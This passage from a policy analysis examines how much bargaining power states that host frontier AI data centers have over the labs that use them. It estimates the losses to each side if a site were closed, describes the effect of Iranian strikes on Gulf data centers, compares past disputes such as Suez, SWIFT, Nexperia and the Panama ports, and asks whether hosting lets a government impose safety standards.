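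Oil companies also had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies bring the valuable part with them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this difference when comparing oil concessions with the "sovereign AI" that companies sell to governments. It adds that a company that appears to be supplying a resource may also be extracting one, such as the host's data. The Gulf also lacks a large cost advantage that would keep labs there. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimated that the total cost of a 100-megawatt site would be about the same in the UAE as in the United States, though it called the figures provisional.

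Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the host's position is stronger. They argue that a government can more easily regulate a company that has sunk money into its territory than one that serves it from abroad. They also compare hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and think that even a single-digit share of the world's computing could give a host or a group of hosts real power if they could credibly threaten to take it offline.

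Switching off a cluster costs the host more than an oil embargo costs an OPEC member, and is harder to sustain. The host loses that computing time for good while the chips keep aging, whereas an oil producer that cuts production can sell the same oil later, perhaps at a higher price.

The explanation on VoxEU suggests that Vernon's bargain could return once a host stops expanding. While a host is still expanding, it has a strong reason to treat its tenants well, because most of the chips it wants have not arrived. That reason would weaken if demand for AI fell or the host had built everything it planned. The host would then be most tempted to seize a site just after a delivery of new chips, when computing was scarce and expensive.

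### Surveillance and denial

Vernon's theory is about one company and one host. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks, such as the global networks that carry money and information. In many networks, most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it against other states if its own laws and institutions allow this.

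"Weaponized Interdependence" describes two ways a state can use its control over a network's hub. In the panopticon effect, the state learns what others are doing from the traffic that passes through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, it cuts others off from the hub. States have used SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers, for both. After the September 11 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT's payment records by subpoena. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

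Farrell and Newman found that the United States could deny other states access to financial networks only if its allies agreed. It could monitor internet communications alone, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off from them. The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that Washington has since found a way to deny foreigners at least one kind of internet service, though the legality of doing so is doubtful.

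The United States has the hubs in AI. It hosts most of the world's AI computing, licenses the chips and is home to the leading labs. It can monitor chip buyers through its reporting requirements and deny them chips by refusing shipments.

The UAE is not in a comparable position, because the first stage of its campus will have about 1.5 percent of the world's AI computing and most users will never depend on it. The UAE could still become a regional hub if hospitals, banks and ministries in neighboring countries came to rely on models running in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government could then interrupt their service. Good encryption would make their data harder to read, but the government might still learn who was using the service and how heavily.

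### Comparing the lab's loss with the host's

A host doesn't need to be a hub to have leverage over a particular lab. Suppose it threatens to close the site where the lab rents its computing. A simple estimate of what the lab would lose is:

lab's loss = share of its computing in the host × monthly value of all its computing × months needed to replace it

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices. At that rate, a hypothetical lab using 2,000 megawatts worldwide would use about $4 billion worth of computing a month.

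If the lab has 5 percent of its computing in the host state, it might find 100 megawatts elsewhere within three months. If it has 40 percent there, it needs 800 megawatts, and probably new buildings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average time from project approval to first operation in the United States at 24 months.

The host loses rent, future chips, reputation and security ties. Suppose its companies own the site and the chips, and need 12 months to find another tenant. Suppose also that Washington responds by delaying chips for another 1,000 megawatts that the host is building, which sets those sites back a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million. At that rate, the delay would cost the host about $5.4 billion.

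| | 5% of the lab's computing | 40% of the lab's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the host | 100 megawatts | 800 megawatts |
| Time to replace it | 3 months | 24 months |
| **Lab's loss** | **$0.6 billion** | **$38.4 billion** |
| Host's lost rent over 12 months | $2.4 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Host's loss from delayed chips | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| **Host's loss, before reputation and security ties** | **$7.8 billion** | **$24.6 billion** |

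If the lab had 5 percent of its computing in the host state, the host would lose 13 times as much as the lab, so the lab could safely ignore the threat. At 40 percent, the lab would lose more than the host. Its loss would be 64 times as large as at 5 percent, because the share is eight times as large and takes eight times as long to replace.

Reputation and security ties have no market price, but the table shows how highly the host would have to value them for its total loss to exceed the lab's. In the 40 percent case, the threshold is about $14 billion. A small state that relies on American air defenses could easily value them at more than that.

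The estimate of the lab's loss is rough. The lab might lose less, because it would stop paying rent on the closed site and would drop its least valuable work first. It could lose more if customers left for a rival and never came back. The table also assumes that replacement computing arrives all at once. If it arrived steadily over the 24 months, the lab would lose about $19 billion, which is less than the host would lose.

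The host's loss also depends heavily on who owns the chips. If an American cloud company owned them, it would collect most of the rent, and the host might lose only the fifth or so that pays for the building and power, or $3.8 billion in the 40 percent case. The host's total loss would then fall to about $9 billion, making its threat much more credible. G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, which would give the Emirati government more reason to keep the site open.

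A host can also make a smaller threat, such as cutting off a tenth of the 800 megawatts for one month, which would cost each side about $160 million. The host could call the cut rationing, and the lab would know that it could happen again.

### The Brookings argument about structural dependence

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) warns about situations like the 40 percent case. It argues that if a large part of American AI depended on foreign sites, host states could gain "structural leverage" over American technological and economic decisions. They could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the United States would struggle to escape it because moving the computing would be slow and expensive.

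Brookings compares reliance on training clusters abroad with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. That dependence grew out of many commercial decisions that each made sense at the time, not out of a strategic plan. If training clusters became similarly concentrated abroad, the United States might also have to promise to defend the countries that host them.

Brookings acknowledges limits to the argument. It calls the comparison with Taiwan imperfect and considers AI data centers unlikely to become as concentrated as chipmaking. It does not conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable, because the risk varies with who operates the site, what work the site does and how closely the host's aims match America's. This first paper in a series leaves the likelihood and severity of each risk to later ones. Most of the world's AI computing is still in the United States, so the paper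 describes a possible future more than the present.

A lab has three main ways to avoid such dependence, and each has a drawback. It can spread its computing over several countries, so that no host has more than a few percent of it. This works well for inference, but a lab with many small sites may have nowhere to train its largest model.

A lab can also sign short leases, so that it can leave when a host becomes demanding. But a short lease gives the host an earlier chance to refuse renewal. Developers need long commitments from tenants to finance a site, so a lab that insists on a short lease will probably pay more or get less computing.

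The lab's third option is to keep its work easy to move. Brookings notes that companies can place training almost anywhere, whereas inference often benefits from being near users. Companies have the most freedom to choose a training site before construction. Once a training run needs a particular large cluster, the lab may have to wait two years for an equivalent one elsewhere. Inference is easier to move, although some countries' data laws require certain work to stay within their borders.

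Spare capacity matters more than any of these. In the 40 percent case, a lab that could replace the 800 megawatts within three months would lose $4.8 billion instead of $38.4 billion, far less than the host would lose. But few labs can hold that many chips in reserve when computing is scarce.

### The Iranian attacks and the campus redesign

The calculation assumes that the host decides whether the site stays open, but an enemy can force it to close. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The attacks damaged the structures and interrupted the power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

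In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran said it had fired missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain. Satellite images showed damage to two of them, according to *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

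Iran's April video threatening the Abu Dhabi campus included a map that placed it near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The campus's location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map was right, The Straits Times reported.

The reported redesign would keep the first gigawatt at the original site, with added protection, and spread the later data centers across the country. Officials were considering facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The plans also included missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision, and G42 said only that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

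Some of this protection is fairly cheap. Perimeter walls and armor for the servers would add about 5 to 7 percent to a site's cost, according to a company that sells such equipment. That figure would not cover air defenses or a tunnel through a mountain.

### What war does to the returns

Before the war, the UAE's main attraction was speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a data center there took about 22 months from approval to first operation, two months less than in the United States. Their financial model of a 100-megawatt site put its value over its working life 3.5 percent above that of an American one. They then added three costs of war:

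| Scenario | Construction delay | Increase in building costs, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

In a long war, the UAE would fall from first to sixth among the ten countries in the model. A short war would do little damage by comparison. Good data on the war's effects are scarce, and the scenarios are only illustrative.

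Even the long-war scenario may be too mild. The study cites one estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf had risen nineteen-fold, to 5 percent of the amount covered, which is five times the rate in that scenario. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner might insure only part of a site.

The scenarios also leave out the revenue a site would lose after a direct hit. Six months offline would cost a 100-megawatt AI data center about $1.2 billion, roughly 12 percent of the model's $10 billion lifetime value for an American site. That loss is larger than the gap between the no-war and long-war scenarios. A company deciding whether to build in the Gulf therefore has to think mainly about the chance of a hit, which the model does not estimate.

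Strong demand could still outweigh these costs. In the same model, a 5 percent increase in revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, so a company that can't get computing anywhere else may accept the risk.

### How the war changed each side's position

The war gave the labs and cloud companies more bargaining power with Gulf hosts. They can ask for lower rents, more backup sites and air defenses paid for by the host government. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf, expects projects to be delayed and diversified rather than abandoned, and thinks cloud companies may want more redundancy before they move sensitive work to the region. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

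OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, though it says it is still making good progress in the UAE. If it left, the Emirati government would have trouble finding another tenant as large.

The Gulf states have kept some of their bargaining power, however. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that the strikes did not end the region's AI ambitions. Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, says customer demand has not slowed, and Amazon has since promised up to 50 megawatts of computing in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Gulf money also gives AI companies a reason to stay on good terms with the Gulf states. In July, MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest funds ever devoted to AI deals.

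The UAE's support for American operations helped it win easier access to chips from Washington in July, when the war had made its campus less attractive to investors. But it also needs American interceptors and intelligence more than before, so it has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington over a lab.

That could change if Gulf governments decide that the alliance endangers them. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that they are asking whether their alignment with Washington caused the threat instead of protecting them from it. A government that concluded the alignment was the cause would value its security ties less, and would have less reason to avoid threatening an American tenant.

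Replacing one campus with several smaller sites would make the UAE's data centers harder to destroy, but it would also reduce the country's leverage over its tenants. Unless very fast links connect them, smaller sites suit inference better than a single large training run, and a lab can move inference to another country more easily than training.

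## What past disputes over foreign-hosted infrastructure show

No host state is known to have closed or seized a frontier data center to pressure a foreign lab, so any estimate of how such a dispute would end is partly a guess. But governments have fought over other infrastructure that foreigners owned or depended on. A common view is that whoever physically holds the site wins, unless the other side controls something the site needs to run. Five disputes between 1956 and 2026, including one over hosted data, offer a test of that view.

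### The Suez Canal, 1956

The Suez Canal Company was registered in Egypt, but it had its headquarters in Paris and mostly British and French shareholders. The British government held 44 percent of the shares. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company on July 26, 1956, although its concession was due to end in 1968 and the canal would then have passed to Egypt anyway.

The Egyptian Mission to the United Nations argued that Egypt could nationalize the Suez Canal Company like any other Egyptian company, and promised to respect the 1888 convention that guaranteed passage to all ships. Bar-On's *Suez Crisis (1956–1957)* finds nothing illegal in the nationalization, since Nasser had promised to compensate the shareholders and keep the canal open. Britain and France wanted an international body to run the canal instead.

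The Suez Canal needed skilled pilots to guide ships through its narrow channel, and most were foreigners. One night in September, 93 pilots walked out. That left Egypt with 65, only 33 of them experienced on the canal, according to Time's *Nasser Reacts*. Traffic continued without interruption. A convoy of 13 ships left Port Said within hours, and another of 29 arrived there from the Red Sea on schedule. Egypt rushed 60 more of its own pilots through a month's training, and others came from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

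Britain and France then tried to take the canal by force. Israel invaded Egypt on October 29 under a secret agreement with them, and British and French troops took Port Said, at the northern end of the canal, a week later. Egypt sank ships in the canal, which stayed closed until April 1957. Britain needed American financial help to support the pound, and the United States withheld it until Britain agreed to leave. The last British and French troops left on December 22.

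Egypt's financial position was weaker. Ships were still paying 60 percent of the tolls into the company's old accounts in London and Paris or into blocked accounts elsewhere. Britain and the United States had also frozen $280 million of Egyptian assets, and Time wrote in 1958 that the freeze hurt Nasser.

That April, with the World Bank mediating, Egypt agreed to pay 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, or about $81 million, and to let the company keep all its assets outside Egypt. The company kept 5.3 million pounds in tolls it had already collected as part of the payment, and Egypt would pay the rest in six interest-free installments ending in January 1964 (Hansard, *Suez Canal Compensation Agreement*). The frozen assets were worth more than three times the compensation, so Egypt had a good reason to settle. In 1959 it also agreed to pay Britain £27.5 million for other British property it had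 taken (Hansard, 1959).

### SWIFT's servers in Virginia

SWIFT, the bank messaging network, is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. In 2001 its main data centers were in the Netherlands and in Culpeper, Virginia. To protect against data loss, SWIFT processed every message at both centers and kept copies for 124 days, according to Köppel's *The International Dimension of the SWIFT Affair* (2011). Messages about payments within Europe, such as one from Madrid to Munich, were therefore also stored in Virginia.

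In 1998, after the bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, the CIA and the US Treasury asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that the government could get the records more efficiently from the banks and that SWIFT had no means of searching its own messages.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury switched from requests to subpoenas. It relied on a 1977 law that gives the president emergency economic powers, so it did not need a judge's approval. Such subpoenas usually cover particular accounts or transactions, but the Treasury sent SWIFT about one a month that each covered a huge number of messages, and the first ones covered every message from a given period. SWIFT gave the Treasury copies of the messages from its Virginia servers, and officials searched them for names and accounts.

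SWIFT's nationality did not protect the data, because a readable copy was on American soil and the company could not refuse without breaking American law. It could have challenged the subpoenas in court but never did.

SWIFT negotiated for safeguards. In 2002 it asked for an independent auditor, and the Treasury chose Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor for American intelligence agencies. In late 2003 SWIFT's managers discussed pulling out, and the administration invited them to Washington to meet Alan Greenspan, chair of the Federal Reserve, and Robert Mueller, director of the FBI. SWIFT stayed, and in 2004 it got a narrower definition of terrorism and permission for two of its officials to attend searches. Köppel doubts that this attendance achieved much, because the officials could not use the search software or see the results.

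European authorities had legal grounds to object but did little. SWIFT told the central banks that oversee it about the program, but they had no power to punish SWIFT and relied on persuasion. The public found out from American newspapers in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian and EU law. The commission could not issue binding orders, the public prosecutor declined to act, and the prime minister called the program an "absolute necessity". In December 2008 the commission cleared SWIFT, mainly because SWIFT had since added protections.

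### The move to Switzerland and the 2010 treaty

The most important of those protections was moving European data out of Virginia. In 2007 SWIFT announced that it would divide its network into two zones and build a center in Switzerland. Messages within Europe would stay in the Dutch and Swiss centers. Countries outside Europe could choose where SWIFT processed their data, and most chose the European centers.

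Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorism judge, warned that the move could seriously weaken the American program (quoted in Agence Europe, *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem*, 2009). The new system started in January 2010. SWIFT (2010) said that any legal request for data in the European centers would now have to go through European or Swiss judicial procedures. The European Commission (2010) acknowledged that a "significant volume" of the data the Treasury had been receiving was no longer in the United States.

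The Treasury could still subpoena whatever remained in Virginia, but for the rest it needed Europe's consent. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010. A second agreement took effect that August, and it set up this procedure, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010):

1. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request and gives a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. The request must explain why the data is necessary, be as narrow as possible and leave out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area.
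2. Europol checks the request against those conditions. If Europol approves it, the request becomes legally binding in the EU.
3. SWIFT sends the data to the Treasury, which has no direct access to the European servers.
4. Treasury analysts can search for a person only if they already have evidence linking that person to terrorism. Independent overseers, including one the European Commission appoints, can block a search.
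5. The Treasury deletes data it has not used within five years.

Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice, but the Treasury may keep the data it already has, under the same rules.

Europol had an interest in approving the transfers because it could ask the Treasury to run searches for it. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors reported that the American requests were too vague to check properly and that Europol had approved them anyway. The treaty still gave Europe formal limits on the program and a right to end it. European regulators had criticized the program since 2006, but the United States accepted a binding treaty only after SWIFT's move had ended its direct access to much of the data. The move had taken SWIFT more than two years and required a new data center.

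### Cutting off Iranian banks

In March 2012, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) banned companies from supplying financial messaging to Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Two days later SWIFT disconnected about 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). SWIFT (2012) explained that it had to comply because it was incorporated under Belgian law. The EU was using its authority over the company, so the location of the servers did not matter.

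Six years later, that authority was not enough to keep some Iranian banks connected. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran and told SWIFT to comply with its renewed sanctions or face sanctions itself. The EU's blocking statute forbade European companies to comply. SWIFT suspended the banks anyway, citing the "stability and integrity of the global financial system", according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018). SWIFT had more to fear from the United States than from the EU, because a payments network is of little use to banks that cannot deal in dollars.

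### Dubai Ports World, 2006

The government of Dubai owns the port operator Dubai Ports World. In early 2006 the company was completing a $6.8 billion purchase of P&O, a British company that ran terminals at several American ports, including New York, Baltimore and Miami. The American terminals were only about a tenth of the business. Port authorities generally owned the land, and the US Coast Guard and customs service would stay in charge of security.

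CFIUS cleared the deal in January, after Dubai Ports World gave it written security assurances. In February, members of both parties in Congress objected to letting an Arab government's company run American terminals. President George W. Bush threatened to veto any bill to stop it. On March 8 a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal. The next day Dubai Ports World announced that it would transfer the terminals to an American owner, and in December it agreed to sell them to a division of the insurer AIG.

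Dubai Ports World agreed to sell P&O's US port operations because it expected Congress to pass a law against the deal, though Congress never did. It kept the rest of P&O. The episode showed that executive branch approval does not protect a foreign investor from the legislature.

The United States needed Dubai's Jebel Ali port, which the US Navy used more than any other foreign port. The Emirati government did not threaten to close the port, presumably because it valued the security partnership far more than a few terminals.

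### Nexperia, 2025 to 2026

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. Nexperia makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, in Germany and Britain. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan, China, cut up and packaged the wafers for about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

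In September 2025, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, told parliament that he had no legal basis to investigate Israeli data on Microsoft's servers. A week later, on September 30, he used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. His ministry feared that Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech and ran Nexperia, was moving Nexperia's technology and production to China. In early October, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a court-appointed manager.

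Court documents showed that American officials had also wanted Zhang removed. They had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace him as chief executive to escape the export restrictions that applied to Wingtech.

China's commerce ministry responded on October 4 by banning exports from the Dongguan plant. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. Nexperia then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so each half of the company was withholding what the other needed. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on October 30, Beijing began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on November 19.

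Although the Dutch government had backed down, the court had not, and a year later Nexperia was operating as two rival businesses. The Chinese side had started looking for wafers elsewhere in late 2025, and by September 2026 it had resumed work in Dongguan and largely rebuilt its supply chain. The Dutch headquarters could not get financial information from its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

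Wingtech and Nexperia are now suing each other, each in its home country. A court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and others, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026). Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan in damages, China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports. In November, Nexperia began a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam accusing Wingtech and others of building a competing supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

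In mid-November the Amsterdam court put new limits on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia. Wingtech's shares have fallen more than 70 percent this year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company.

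### The Panama Canal ports, 2025 to 2026

A Panamanian government agency runs the Panama Canal, but for almost thirty years a subsidiary of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison ran the ports at its two ends, Balboa and Cristóbal. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he claimed that China was operating the canal and promised to take it back. In March, CK Hutchison agreed in principle to sell the two ports and about 40 others worldwide to a group including the American investor BlackRock and the shipping company MSC. Beijing objected and announced a competition review, and the sale stalled.

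China could delay the sale because CK Hutchison has its headquarters and much of its business under Chinese jurisdiction, but China had no such power over the ports in Panama. In January 2026 Panama's supreme court struck down the contract that let the company run them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *CK Hutchison seeks over $1.5 billion from Panama over port*. The government took over the ports in February and brought in subsidiaries of Maersk and MSC, two shipping companies, as temporary operators. MSC had been trying to buy the ports, and its subsidiary now ran one of them.

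On February 4, CK Hutchison notified Panama of a dispute under an investment treaty, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *CK Hutchison comienza arbitraje contra Panamá y reclama más de $1,500 millones* (2026). In August it began arbitration, seeking more than $1.5 billion, as gCaptain's *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets* (2026) reported. Its subsidiary has a separate arbitration under the port contract, according to Newsroom Panama's *China Via CK Hutchison is Claiming More than $1.5 Billion from Panama* (2026).

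Panama will pay an international law firm $3.8 million to defend it against CK Hutchison, according to La Prensa's *MEF pagará $3.8 millones a firma internacional por arbitraje con CK Hutchison* (2026). Panama can't yet know what the takeover will cost, because such cases often last for years. Including this claim, the arbitration demands against the country total about $11 billion, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *El mapa de los arbitrajes que enfrenta Panamá por $10,973.4 millones* (2026).

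### Does possession win?

| Dispute | Who held the site | Law that mattered most | Essential input | Who gave way | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez | Egypt | Egyptian | Pilots, whom Egypt replaced | Britain and France | War, a five-month closure and $81 million in compensation |
| SWIFT data, 2001–10 | The United States and the Netherlands, with a copy each | American, then a treaty | None in dispute | SWIFT at first, then both governments in part | A new data center and network |
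| SWIFT and Iran, 2012 and 2018 | Not relevant | EU in 2012, American in 2018 | Access to the dollar system | SWIFT, both times | Iranian banks lost their connection |
| Dubai Ports World | The United States | American | None in dispute | Dubai Ports World | Sale of about a tenth of the business |
| Nexperia | The Netherlands and China, with part each | Dutch and Chinese | European wafers and Chinese packaging | The Dutch government, but not the court | Stopped car production and a divided company |
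| Panama ports | Panama | Panamanian | Port operators, whom Panama replaced | CK Hutchison | Unknown, with claims of more than $1.5 billion |

The Suez, Dubai and Panama disputes support the claim about physical possession. In each, the host country got its way, and the foreign company had nothing the host could not replace or do without. But possession settled only who would run the site. The amount Egypt paid over Suez depended on its assets frozen in London and Washington, and Panama may still have to pay for its ports.

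The Nexperia dispute supports the exception for essential inputs, but an input is essential only until the other side finds a substitute. Egypt found new pilots within weeks, while Nexperia's Chinese operations took most of a year to replace their European wafers. China's export ban worked quickly because carmakers kept few spare chips and ran out long before Nexperia could move its packaging elsewhere.

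SWIFT fits the claim poorly. Because SWIFT had servers in Virginia, Washington could read European data, but it could not make the company keep the data there. In both disputes over Iranian banks, the outcome depended on which government could threaten the company, not on where its machines were. Hosting therefore seems to matter less when the owner can move the valuable part.

American preferences explain the results almost as well as possession does. Washington opposed the invasion of Egypt, wanted SWIFT's data, wanted Zhang out of Nexperia and wanted CK Hutchison out of Panama, and it largely got its way each time. In the Dubai dispute, Congress and the president disagreed, and Congress won. Only Suez helps separate the two explanations. The United States also wanted some form of international control over the canal, but Egypt refused and kept control. Washington was unwilling to use force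 over this, so the case shows only that a state in possession can prevail against a fairly weak American preference.

Five cases also cannot show how often each outcome occurs. All five are well-known disputes, so they leave out cases in which a company quietly gave in to a host after a phone call or a government decided not to make a threat. Two are unfinished. The reasoning also risks being circular, because it is easy to call an input "essential" after seeing who won. A fairer test would estimate beforehand how long each side needed to replace what the other supplied, and how long it could wait.

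### Where AI data centers differ

Ships that avoided the Suez Canal had to sail around Africa, but users of an AI model might not notice if the lab started answering their requests from another country, as long as it had spare chips there. Without spare chips, the lab would face a delay like SWIFT's, which needed more than two years to open its Swiss center.

SWIFT's duplicate data center protected its records against fires and power failures, but in 2001 SWIFT discovered that the center also gave a second government access to them. Similarly, a lab that runs its best model in five countries gives five governments a chance to obtain the weights. Encryption makes this much harder than it was for the US Treasury, which could order SWIFT to hand over messages that SWIFT could read and copy.

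Model weights also differ from a canal because they can be deleted or copied. The Suez Canal Company could withdraw its pilots but not the canal. A lab can delete its weights from a seized data center, or withdraw the keys to them, leaving the host with only the building and its chips. But a settlement is harder to enforce, because a government that returned the weights could keep a copy, whereas Egypt could not have returned the canal and also kept it.

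Chips lose value while the lawyers argue. Suppose a host seized the $10 billion data center from the earlier example when it was new, and the dispute followed the Suez timetable. With equipment that lasts four years and buildings that last 15, the site's value would fall like this:

| Time after seizure | Stage of the Suez dispute | Equipment | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nationalization | $8.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
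| 21 months | Compensation agreement | $4.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 7 years and 5 months | Last installment due | None | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

A host that seized a computing site could owe its market value at the time of the seizure, $10 billion plus interest, and the site could be worth a tenth of that by the time the host finished paying. Egypt, by contrast, paid for the Suez Canal, which still earns money.

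A seized data center would also need more from abroad than the canal did. In this respect it resembles Nexperia's Dongguan plant, which had the workers and machines but depended on wafers from Europe. The host would have longer than the plant did to find a substitute, because the seized chips would keep working for several years. But there are far fewer suppliers of advanced chips than there were of canal pilots.

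## Whether hosting lets a government set safety standards

A government that hosts a frontier cluster could use its position to ask for safer models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect host countries to "shape the future of AI", including the values it contains. Egan (2025) makes a similar claim about suppliers in *Global Compute and National Security*, arguing that the nation that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use.

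For a host state, the argument has four premises:

1. Frontier models need large data centers.
2. The host can see what runs in a data center on its territory, or set conditions on it.
3. The lab cannot leave cheaply.
4. The host wants stricter safety than the lab would choose, and can judge whether it is getting it.

The host can set safety standards for the models trained there if all four are true, but if one is false, the others may not help much. For example, a lab that could not train its models elsewhere could still mislead a government that has nobody who can interpret a safety test.

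### Do frontier models need large data centers?

Egan says each advance at the frontier still takes exponentially more computing. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for training good models cheaply, wanted more chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipping advanced chips were.

However, matching an existing model gets cheaper. Egan reports that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. Suppose a lab trains a model on the whole first stage of Stargate UAE for 90 days, using about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. At Egan's rate, and with the same chips, another lab could later match that model in 90 days with a much smaller site:

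| Time after the first model | Operations needed | Size of site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 200 megawatts |
| 16 months | 4 × 10²⁶ | 50 megawatts |
| 32 months | 10²⁶ | 12.5 megawatts |
| 59 months | 10²⁵ | 1.25 megawatts |

After 32 months, the site would be too small to fall under either of New York's proposed limits on data centers. Distillation, which means training on the first model's answers, could shorten that time. A host can therefore influence the newest models for a few years, but it can't keep control of any particular ability.

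Falling costs also weaken laws that use a fixed number of operations to decide which models to regulate, because models below the threshold become more capable as algorithms improve. Thresholds can also miss the dangerous narrow models that Sastry and colleagues warn about, so President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Regulators can estimate the number of operations before there is a finished model to test, which makes thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine, but not for showing which ones are safe.

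A lab could also split a training run between countries. Chips normally exchange results after every step of training, which is slow over long distances. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining it with the others. With eight groups, the method worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though the models were small. That year Google also trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers, using its own fast network.

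If a lab divided 5 × 10²⁶ operations equally among ten countries, each would host 5 × 10²⁵, half of California's threshold. The hosts might not realize that a frontier run was under way unless they compared records. The lab would still need the same total computing, but each host could threaten to withhold only a tenth of it.

### Can the host see or condition the work?

A host can learn more than its electricity meters show by writing its demands into the agreement that brings the data center to the country. A lab can agree by contract to do things no law requires, such as announcing large training runs, handing over test results or admitting outside testers.

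Yu (2026) objects in *The AI Race Beyond Chips* that hosting hardware does not amount to governing it. A government cannot enforce the promises it received if it cannot audit what runs in a facility on its own territory. Control of the computing depends on financing and operating agreements, which are rarely public and to which the host government may not be a party.

The host may also see only part of a model's development. A lab could do most of the training in Abu Dhabi, then move the weights to Texas for the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Safety-testing the unfinished model in Abu Dhabi would give weak evidence about the version people use. The contract could cover later versions too, but the host would depend on the lab to report them.

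### Can the lab leave?

A lab that depends heavily on one country's data centers might need years to replace them. But it usually agrees to the host's terms beforehand, when it can still choose another country. A host that waits until the lab is dependent can ask for more, but other labs may then avoid the country.

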